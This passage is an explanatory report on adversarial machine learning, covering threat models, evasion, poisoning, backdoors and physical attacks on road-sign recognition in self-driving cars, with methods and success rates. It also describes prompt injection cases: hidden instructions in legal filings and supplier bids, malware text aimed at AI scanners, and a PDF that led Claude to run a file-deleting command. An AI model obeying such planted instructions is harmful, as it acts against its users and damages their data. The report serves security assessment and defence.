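# Deliberate attacks on machine learning in military, legal and self-driving systems: threat models, evidence and defences

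## What it means to attack a machine-learning system on purpose

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make a machine-learning system fail, and of how to prevent it. Such systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and the attacks exploit what they learned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves ordinary computer intrusion to traditional cybersecurity. Altering a picture so that software mislabels it is an attack on a model, whereas stealing the password to the server that runs the software is an attack on a computer. The best-known examples of attacks on models are stop signs with stickers on them, military trucks painted to confuse recognition software, and court filings with hidden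 text meant for a language model. A few shared ideas explain most of them.

### How a model reaches an answer

An image classifier takes in a picture and assigns it a label. The picture is stored as a list of numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue at each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. The classifier multiplies, adds and rescales these numbers through many layers to produce a score for each possible label, such as "stop sign", "speed limit" or "yield", and then picks the label with the highest score.

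The model's answer depends on its weights, often millions of numbers set during training. To train the model, a program runs it on labelled examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. In deployment, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model runs on new pictures that have no labels.

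An object detector locates objects in an image as well as classifying them. It scores many candidate boxes of different sizes and positions, and keeps those with high enough confidence scores. Vehicles and drones need detectors because their cameras record whole scenes rather than images already cropped to one object, such as a stop sign. A detector can miss an object or report one that is not there. Vassilev and colleagues point out that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because the attacker must defeat the classification in several boxes at different scales.

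### Why a small change can alter the answer

Training rewards a model for correct answers on the examples supplied, but it does not require its answers to stay the same when someone slightly alters an image in a way that would not occur in an ordinary photograph.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to show how tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's score. Suppose a model computes its score by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who can change each number by at most ε raises those with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every change pushes the score in the same direction. The total shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the count of input numbers. Even when ε is too small to see, the shift can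 be large because n is large. With ε at 0.007 and a picture of 150,528 numbers, the score moves by about 1,054 times m. Random noise of the same size changes the score little, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums themselves, share the weakness of weighted sums because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Changing each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file records, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, gave it.

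That explains how small shifts add up, but not why the harmful directions exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that they come from the data. Pictures contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see, and a model trained only for accuracy will use them. To test this, they altered training pictures slightly so that an existing classifier gave each one a different label, then assigned that label to the picture. A picture of a dog, for example, could be labelled as a cat. The pictures looked mislabelled to humans, yet a new model trained on them did well on unaltered test pictures. The alterations must therefore have carried usable information about the new labels.

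The experiment is strong evidence that such patterns exist but weaker evidence that they explain all adversarial examples, and Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns are useful features, because a model should be able to learn good general representations from useful features alone. The dispute matters to an assessor because a weakness that comes from the data should reappear in any model trained on similar data, whereas a blind spot in one set of weights might disappear when the model is retrained.

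### The standard formulation

Most technical work states the attacker's problem in a form close to that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

**maximise L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε**

Here x is the original input, such as the numbers that make up a photograph of a stop sign, and y is its correct label. The model's weights are θ, which the attacker does not change. The change d is a list of numbers, one to be added to each number in x. L is the loss, so a high value means the model is badly wrong about x + d. The bars around d denote its size, and ε is the largest size allowed. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit", instead chooses d to make the loss for that label as small as possible.

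Most of the assumptions are in the limit on what the attacker may change. Under one common measure, no pixel value may change by more than ε, which spreads a faint disturbance over the whole image. Other measures permit large changes to a few pixels. For an adversarial patch, a printed pattern covering part of an object or scene, the natural limit is a region within which the attacker may change anything, leaving the rest of the image untouched. Mądry and colleagues cover all these cases by referring to a set of allowed changes.

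An attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient, which gives, for every number in x, whether raising it would raise the loss. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims whatever exceeds the limit, and repeats. This search usually works well, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst case, so a failed search does not prove that no harmful change exists. The defender tries to choose θ so that the loss stays low even after the worst allowed d.

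Early work on image networks looked for the smallest change that flips the label. In *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) regard the resulting habit of equating attacks with tiny changes as the field's main misconception about evasion. Minimal changes help researchers study how unstable a model is, but a real attacker has no reason to keep changes small and will make them as large as the constraints allow to make the model confidently wrong. Those constraints do not always include being invisible. A malware writer, for example, can change a program freely as long as it still does its damage. Evidence that a model withstands invisible changes therefore reveals little about whether it would withstand an attack with a visible sticker.

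### When the change has to survive the world

An attacker who alters a physical object, such as a road sign, has less control over what the model receives than one who alters a digital file, which reaches the model unchanged. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists several reasons. Distance and angle change continuously as a camera approaches the sign, and light and weather vary too. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background. The camera may not register very fine changes, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

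A physical attack therefore solves a harder version of the same problem. The attacker takes many views of the object, some photographed and some simulated, instead of one picture x, and looks for a single d, confined to the object's surface, that works on average across them. The resulting change is visible, so Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers resemble graffiti so that people would think nothing of them.

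They also tested classifiers they had built themselves, not the driving system of a production car. In their survey in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe the perception model as one stage in a chain. Sensors and the software that cleans and combines their data come before it, and the vehicle's planning and control come after it. A wrong label has to get through planning and control before a car runs a stop sign.

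### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

The attacks described so far are all forms of **evasion**, in which the attacker manipulates the inputs and leaves the finished model unchanged. Evasion does not require optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fraudulent websites that imitate real ones. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

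**Poisoning** happens earlier, when attackers tamper with the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam. The attackers sent it messages full of ordinary dictionary words. Once the filter had trained on them as spam, it gave those words higher spam scores and became more likely to block legitimate mail.

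A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A sign classifier with a backdoor might label every normal stop sign correctly but label a stop sign with a certain small mark as a speed-limit sign. Ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to break into anyone's training process. Biggio and Roli describe corrupted models released publicly in the hope that others will build them into their products.

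**Prompt injection** is an attack on language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. The attacker places text in material that the model will read, and the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker does not need the model's gradients to do this. For example, a company might ask an assistant to summarise bids from suppliers, one of which contains the sentence "rank this offer first". The injection works if the assistant complies.

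### What the attacker knows

In a **white-box** attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights. Few outsiders have that knowledge, but testers assume it to examine the worst case. In a **black-box** attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can evade a classifier using only its final label, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Many real cases lie in between, and Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker has no knowledge of the system. For example, someone who targets a sign classifier knows that it takes in pixels and learned from pictures of signs.

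An attacker who cannot query the target may build the attack on a different model and hope for **transfer**, meaning that the attack also works on the target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured transfer between six small classifiers of handwritten digits. They altered images until one model misclassified all of them, then tested the other five on the same images. Their error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. An attack's success rate on the attacker's own model is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another.

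### From spam filters to image classifiers

The field grew out of work on spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a message past a simple filter and leave it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. From 2005 they put their text inside images, and when filters began extracting it, they added noise to the images. By 2006 researchers had poisoned a system that generated signatures of computer worms, and Barreno and colleagues had divided attacks into those on training and those on the finished model. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious PDFs they tried past a nonlinear detector, which they credited to the detector's complexity. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the result to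 the use of an attack suited to simpler models. Biggio's group published a gradient-based attack on nonlinear classifiers the same year, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to defeat detectors of the same type. Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues, while studying what image networks had learned, found that nearly invisible changes to an image could alter its label. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

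### Accidents, attacks and forgeries

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. Gupta and Passerone report that object detectors struggle with bad weather, partly hidden objects and variations in size, and they cite the self-driving Uber that struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, a crash that involved no attacker. Vassilev and colleagues place such flaws outside adversarial machine learning, and the two problems need different measurements. The risk of accident depends on how often difficult inputs occur, which a large test set or many miles of driving can estimate. An attacker searches for difficult inputs, however rare they are. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a classifier was still 51% accurate under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. The researchers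 guaranteed that result by searching until each image failed, but a determined attacker searches in the same way. A good record in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack.

An accident and an attack may still involve the same weakness. Glare can spoil a camera's view of a sign on any bright day. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a research group used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, making a classifier read it as 80. Accident reports can therefore give an attacker ideas, but they cannot show that an attack took place, because that requires evidence that someone arranged the conditions.

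A deepfake, a synthetic video or voice that imitates a real person, is normally meant to deceive people, whereas an adversarial example is meant to deceive a model. A person looking at an altered stop sign usually still sees a stop sign. The distinction depends on the target rather than the technique, and one file can be used to deceive both people and models. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verified identities for US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues count these as evasion because the fraudsters had to get past a face-recognition model. A forger has to deceive both people and a model if a fake video must convince a court and also pass the detection software used by the court's expert.

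## Writing a threat model: who attacks, for what, and with what access

A threat model describes an attacker's aim, knowledge, access, means and constraints. Security engineers write one before they test anything, because a claim that a system resists attack holds only for the attackers they considered. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) showed that a classifier can resist one kind of attacker and fail against a less constrained one. They took a classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes within a fixed limit per pixel. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that a person could still read the digit. When they altered background pixels freely, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing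 a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

An assessor can build a threat model by filling in eight fields. The first covers the asset and the harm, and the other seven cover the attacker's aim, knowledge, access, means, number of attempts, need to stay unnoticed and cheapest alternative.

### The asset, the harm and the aim

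The asset is whatever the system's owner wants to protect, and the harm is what happens when protection fails. For a self-driving car approaching a junction, the asset is the safety of the people there, and the harm is a collision because the car did not stop. An assessor who describes the harm as an event in the world avoids counting every misread sign as a collision, and can also see that some errors do more harm than others. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which does more damage by blocking an important message than by letting an advertisement through.

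An attacker's aim may differ from the harm the attack causes. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign just to make a funny video might cause a collision. Vassilev and colleagues sort aims by what the attacker damages. An integrity violation makes a model give wrong answers, an availability breakdown stops people getting timely answers from it, and a privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data. For generative models they add misuse, in which someone gets around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

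It also matters whether the attacker needs a specific wrong answer. Making a car miss a stop sign is an untargeted attack, because any other label will do. Making the car read the sign as a particular speed limit is a targeted attack. A targeted attack can't be easier than an untargeted one under the same conditions, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success.

### Knowledge and access

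Vassilev and colleagues place a range of grey-box cases between white-box and black-box attacks. An attacker may know a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) without knowing its weights, or may know the whole model but not its training data. The assessor should write down how the attacker would learn each fact. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by a US non-profit research organisation, notes that companies often train open-source architectures on their own data, and that their staff publish papers and blog posts about it. An attacker who reads those posts can build a similar model and practise on it. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* describes how an attacker who has the model itself, for example by stealing it, can prepare and check an attack offline, where the owner has little chance of detecting it. Buying the same make of car or capturing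 a drone might provide a similar opportunity.

Access means what the attacker can control or observe. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control over the training data, their labels, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs it receives in use, and the ability to submit queries and see the answers. The capabilities an attacker needs depend on the attack. Evasion requires control of the inputs, and a backdoor usually requires control of the training data as well.

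An attacker can control a model's inputs without breaking into a computer. MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* covers attackers who influence a model through the place where it collects its data. For example, anyone who can reach a road sign has this kind of access to every self-driving car that passes it.

### Means, attempts and the need to stay unnoticed

An attacker's means include money, skill, time and equipment. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* lists printed patterns, disguises and decoys, which mislead the model, and light sources, which degrade the sensor. The assessor also needs to know how freely the attacker can change the input, and Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the change must preserve. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A malware author can change the code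 in any way that keeps it working. A person entering a guarded building in disguise can look like anybody if the guards see an ordinary face, and a thief alone with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. The most restricted attacker receives an image they did not choose and may change it only in ways nobody could detect.

In that narrow case, the attacker cannot choose the starting input, though many real attackers can. A vandal, for example, can look for a stop sign that is already faded or half hidden by a tree.

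The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate of each one. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Attempts are often not independent, though. A fixed image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same file, so sending the file again gains nothing. An attacker who can submit enough varied inputs may not need to alter any of them. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary examples and hopes that the model gets one wrong, as any model with a non-zero error rate eventually will.

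A threat model should list rehearsals and live attempts separately, because an attacker with a copy of the model can fail thousands of times in private and then act once. It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If spammers choose a method without considering the filter, the defender can collect their messages and train on them. A carmaker that sells cars with a fixed machine-learning model has moved first, and an attacker can study that model until the next update.

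How well an attacker needs to hide the attack depends on who is watching and what they would do about it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that an attacker would have to fool with an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. The people watching are sometimes on the attacker's side, like the audience of a pirated boxing match. Hiding the attack can also achieve little. If an attacker disguises a command to a voice assistant as part of an advertisement, people nearby will still notice it if the device confirms the order aloud.

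### What the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS leave out

The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025, and Vassilev has described it as a document that NIST maintains annually. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it is a good checklist for the aim, knowledge and access fields. It has no heading for what an attack costs, whether the attacker has to avoid notice, or what else the attacker could do. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application.

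Version 2026.07 of ATLAS groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance and gaining access to a model, and adds case studies. Each technique has an evidence rating. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as meaning that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" mark stronger evidence. MITRE gives a rating of "Demonstrated" to hiding instructions from human readers, for example in text the same colour as its background.

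MITRE labels each case study an exercise or an incident, but an assessor who counts only incidents can include unsuccessful attacks and miss serious weaknesses revealed by exercises. One incident concerns malware containing text apparently meant to make language models report the file as harmless. Check Point, the security company that found the malware in 2025, could not get the text to work on the models it tried. In one exercise, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put instructions in a PDF that caused Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run a command deleting the user's files.

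ATLAS also leans towards computer security. MITRE's *Evade AI Model* illustrates evasion with malware detection, network scanning and biometric login, and MITRE (2026) reports expanding the catalogue's coverage of language models and AI agents. ATLAS has entries for stickers and decoys, but its technique records have no field for a technique's price, its legality or easier ways to get the same result. ATLAS also describes many ways to avoid detection, but an assessor still has to decide whether a given attacker needs them.

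### The cheapest alternative

Gilmer and colleagues criticise papers on defences mainly for not asking whether the attacker has an easier route. They identified well over fifty that used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random example and may change it only within a set limit. Such papers often cited dangers to real systems as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether an attacker who wanted to cause that kind of harm would follow the rules.

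An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign could knock the sign down, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of a different sign. None of these requires any knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down hides it from cars at every angle and in any light. Designing a subtle pattern for the sign takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not transfer to the model in the cars. Wind also blows signs down, so a safe car must already be able to cope with a missing one.

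Likewise, a driver who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it gains little if a person reviews the photograph, whereas obscuring the plate stops both the software and the reviewer from reading it. At a checkpoint with a guard, a good mask that fools both the guard and the camera works better than patterned glasses that fool only the camera. But if nobody checks the software's reading of a plate or face, an attack that fools only the software may be enough.

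Known attackers mostly use simple methods, as this argument predicts. The phishing sites that got past a commercial detector needed no optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a New Jersey man who, according to US federal prosecutors, used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face recognition in a $2.5 million fraud. These cases are good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because attacks that go unnoticed are not recorded.

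This is a good argument against using tiny digital changes as a general measure of security. But a visible sticker could still be harmful, and removing a sign may not always serve the attacker as well as putting a sticker on it.

### When an optimised attack is worth the effort

An optimised attack may be harder to notice. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle attack can be easier to deny and can go undetected for longer. A fallen stop sign endangers human drivers too, so somebody is likely to report it, but a sign that only cars misread might stay up for weeks. This matters to an attacker who needs the effect to last, or who would suffer if people recognised it as deliberate. It matters much less to someone who needs a single failure and can leave before anyone looks.

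It may also be more repeatable. In a passage of his own, Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the paper, who had treated a larger share of wrong answers as evidence of weaker security. He argued that an attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find, highly repeatable and shared between models. A simple gradient method finds an error in most undefended models with very high probability, even though such errors make up a vanishingly small share of all possible inputs. His argument is strongest for digital files. On a road, removing the sign is the more repeatable attack because no two cars get quite the same view.

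Finally, one attack may work on every copy of a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who constructed a single small disturbance that made a network misclassify most of the images they added it to. The same disturbance also worked on networks of different designs. A fleet of cars or drones running identical software should be an even easier target. How much effort this saves the attacker depends on how easily the attack can be copied. A sentence that misleads a document-review tool can go into a thousand documents with almost no extra effort, but someone has to put each sticker on each sign, which may take as long as covering the sign. Because transfer rates vary widely, the attacker also needs a copy of the model or a close substitute to rehearse on, and the next software update may end the advantage.

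### Three attackers compared

A vandal, an army and a litigant can all attack a model through its inputs, but they differ in most other ways. The entries below describe plausible attackers of each kind rather than particular cases.

| Field | Vandal facing a self-driving car | Army facing an enemy's drones | Litigant facing an opponent's or court's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset and harm | Safety of road users; a collision or a blocked road | The drones' ability to find targets; a missed vehicle or a strike on a decoy | A fair outcome; evidence overlooked or a filing summarised wrongly |
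| Aim | Any visible malfunction | Hidden vehicles or false targets | One particular result in one case |
| Knowledge | Public papers and videos | Intelligence, captured drones and its own trials | Perhaps the name of the product |
| Access | Signs and road surfaces | The appearance of its own vehicles and positions | Documents that it files or discloses |
| Means | Paint or stickers and little money | Laboratories, factories and trained units | Ordinary office software, perhaps a hired expert |
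| Attempts | Many, on any passing car | Many, though each may cost lives | Few live attempts; many rehearsals on commercial tools |
| Need to stay unnoticed | Until they have left | Vehicles must escape recognition, though the enemy may expect deception | Strong, because opponents and judges may read the document |
| Cheapest alternative | Cover or remove the sign, or stand in the road | Nets, smoke, ordinary decoys, jamming or shooting down the drone | Persuasive drafting, or burying bad facts among many documents |
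| Motive | Amusement, protest or malice | Military advantage | Winning the case |
| Legality | Usually an offence | Often lawful in war, within limits | Advocacy is lawful; hidden instructions risk penalties |
| Tolerance of failure | High | Low for one crew, higher for a whole force | Low, because the filing carries a name |

The three techniques are similar in that each attacker changes a model's input and leaves its weights alone. The NIST taxonomy classes the sticker and the painted vehicle as evasion and hidden instructions as prompt injection, but notes that both kinds of attack can be integrity violations. Classifying attacks by technique therefore does little to help an assessor predict which of the three attackers to expect, or how each would respond to the same laboratory result.

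Suppose a pattern makes a detector miss an object in 30% of trials. That rate is enough for a vandal, who loses almost nothing when a sticker fails and can wait for the next car. A tank crew would be reckless to rely on the pattern alone, since a drone using the detector would still find them 70% of the time. Their commander might still find the pattern worthwhile, because if the detector otherwise finds every vehicle, it would hide 30 out of 100 on average, and the army could also use nets and decoys. A litigant whose hidden text worked 30% of the time would have to weigh that chance against the risk of discovery, since the penalty could exceed what was at stake in the original dispute.

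The law also affects which methods appeal to an attacker. Altering a stop sign and removing it are both likely to be offences, so a vandal has little legal reason to prefer the more sophisticated method. An army can develop deception with public money and test it at scale. A litigant can lawfully write a document that is clear and persuasive to both people and software. Hiding instructions in it becomes tempting mainly when the litigant would lose with an honest document and expects nobody to check.

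Most systems need several threat models, because a new motive can change other fields of the model. A self-driving car might also face a fraudster who stages a collision to claim compensation. The fraudster needs a particular car to fail at a particular moment and must look like an innocent victim afterwards. Investigators would immediately notice if the stop sign had been knocked down, so a small alteration that looks like ordinary graffiti might suit the fraudster better, even though it is less reliable.

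## Altered road signs, from the laboratory to production cars

Since 2017, researchers have tested altered road signs on increasingly complete systems, from classifiers and detectors to simulated cars and the driver-assistance systems of cars on sale. They measured success differently at each stage, so success rates of 85% in one test and 7% in another do not necessarily conflict. These attacks all change how a sign looks to an image model, whereas written commands on signs target models that can read and follow text.

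### Stickers on a real stop sign

In the best-known tests, from 2017, Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers they had built and whose weights they knew. One recognised 17 types of US road sign and labelled 91% of ordinary test images correctly. The other, which was trained mainly on German signs, got 95.7% right.

In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen and had labelled an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. One set of stickers on a real stop sign made the US classifier report a 45 mph limit from all 15 positions, and a second set did so from 10. Stickers designed for the other classifier made it report a limit of 80 from 12 positions. Some of these results were close.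 For example, from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the US classifier scored the 45 mph label 0.37 and the stop sign label 0.31.

For the road trials, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car and filmed the sign as they drove towards it along a straight track, starting about 250 feet away and travelling at up to 20 mph. They then ran the classifiers on every tenth frame. The stickers produced the chosen wrong label in 84.8% of these frames with the US classifier and 87.5% with the other.

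Eykholt and colleagues cropped each frame by hand and gave the crop to the classifier, so the car itself did not read the sign. When they cropped less precisely, the US classifier gave the chosen label for about 70% of images and a wrong label of any kind for 90%. For the other classifier, the figures were about 60% and 100%. They also assumed that a self-driving car would classify every few frames and take a majority vote. A sticker that produced the chosen label in 84.8% of frames would usually win such a vote, but later tests showed that many cars combine frames in a way that is much less favourable to the attacker.

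### The objection that a car needs a detector

A car needs a detector as well as a classifier. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues therefore ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos that Eykholt's team had made. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The same group had already reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that it could not make a sign that reliably fooled a detector.

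Lu and colleagues gave several reasons. Close cropping and resizing make a distant sign look much like a near one, which removes most of the variation that a moving camera produces before the image reaches the classifier. A detector places its own box around the sign, rarely exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. The classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker has fewer pixels to corrupt. Each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64 pixels and can also use the sign's surroundings.

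They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune. Eykholt's team had designed the stickers for classifiers, so the test measured only whether that attack transferred to a detector. It could not show whether an attack designed for a detector would work.

Such attacks appeared within months. Three of the four objectors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, published one themselves. Their *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) presented physical objects that fooled detectors, though the method needed large changes to the sign. *ShapeShifter* (2018) described a targeted attack on Faster R-CNN.

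Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explained what an attacker must do to hide a stop sign from the YOLO v2 detector. The detector divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. By default, it reports a stop sign if the probability of one is at least 25% in any box. The attacker therefore has to keep that probability below 25% in every box as the sign moves across the grid.

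A printed poster over the sign hid it from YOLO v2 in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Stickers hid it in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The same poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

These results refuted the idea that detectors were safe by design, but they covered distances only up to 30 feet (about 9 metres). A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard. If it has already detected the sign from further away, hiding the sign over the last 9 metres is too late to prevent it from braking. Eykholt and colleagues left the question of moving vehicles open.

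### An altered speed limit on a production camera

Speed-limit signs let researchers attack real cars more directly, because some production systems already acted on them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled it in real driving. In the better-known *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee tested two 2016 Teslas that used cameras from Mobileye, a leading supplier of driver-assistance equipment.

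The researchers first designed stickers to fool a classifier of their own, then put them on a 35 mph sign in front of the Teslas. The camera read the limit as 85. They gradually reduced the number of stickers and found that a single small piece of tape was enough to cause the misreading. Tesla's cruise control could set its speed from the sign, and with that feature on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The testers braked well before it reached that speed.

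In this attack, misreading the sign made the car drive incorrectly, an effect the stop-sign tests had not tried to produce. The final version was simpler than the optimised stickers, so a vandal could use it without knowing any machine learning. But McAfee found that the car sped up only if it had the first version of the cruise-control feature and the driver switched it on in a particular way. A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee described that testing as very limited. Tesla's newest models no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read signs.

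*The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reported that researchers had tricked a Tesla into speeding. McAfee was more cautious and called the work "highly academic". Steve Povolny, the head of McAfee's research team, said in Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* that the team was not suggesting that attackers were likely to start driving cars off the road. Still, many Teslas had the older camera, and neither manufacturer had announced plans to fix it. A weakness in one generation of cameras can stay in use for years after the supplier has fixed it in the next generation.

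### Why missed frames did not become missed stops

Papers on hiding stop signs had mostly reported the share of frames in which a detector missed the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether those misses would make a car run the sign. They tested three earlier attacks on a simulated car, in five pairings with four detectors.

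They printed the altered signs, placed them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. From the film they calculated how often each detector found the sign in each distance band. The simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph while the simulator randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. A tracker linked the remaining detections over time. Planning software from Apollo, the self-driving project of the Chinese company Baidu, decided when to stop, and a controller operated the brakes.

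The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and in 71.2% of frames for the most successful pairing. In ten runs at each speed for each pairing, the car never ran the stop sign.

Wang and colleagues traced this result to the tracker, which deletes an object only after the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames. In one pairing, YOLO v3 detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, just before a car at 30 mph would have to brake. The tracker was therefore still tracking the sign when the car reached that point.

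The 71.2% also exaggerates what the attack achieved. It comes from the pairing with YOLO v2, for which Wang and colleagues measured these detection rates:

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The average covers nine distance bands. In the five furthest, YOLO v2 also failed to detect unaltered signs, yet those bands count as almost perfect successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. An assessor should therefore ask for the miss rate on unaltered signs at the same distances. Eykholt's team avoided this problem in 2017 by counting only positions from which the classifier read an unaltered sign correctly.

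Wang and colleagues then designed their own attack, SysAdv, for the distances that decide whether a car stops, from the furthest point at which the detector can see the sign to the last point at which the car can still brake in time. SysAdv also accounts for an approaching sign looking small in most frames. On average, it raised the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign from zero to about 70%. With YOLO v5, the rate was 10% at 25 mph (after an extra adjustment to the pattern) and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and the attack works better.

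The strength of the car's braking also affected how well the older attacks worked. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², and about 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². With the gentler braking, one of the older attacks made the car run the sign in 20% of runs under one tracker setting and 50% under another, but it never succeeded with the harder braking under either setting. The finding that older attacks had no effect on the whole system therefore depends on how the simulated car tracked signs and braked. None of these tests used a real car, and the attacker always knew the detector's weights.

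### Four cars on sale

Largely the same team then tested real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the same three attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. One car displayed stop signs, two displayed speed limits and one displayed both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers built each attack twice, once against YOLO v5 and once against Faster R-CNN, and relied on transfer to the cars' unknown software. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

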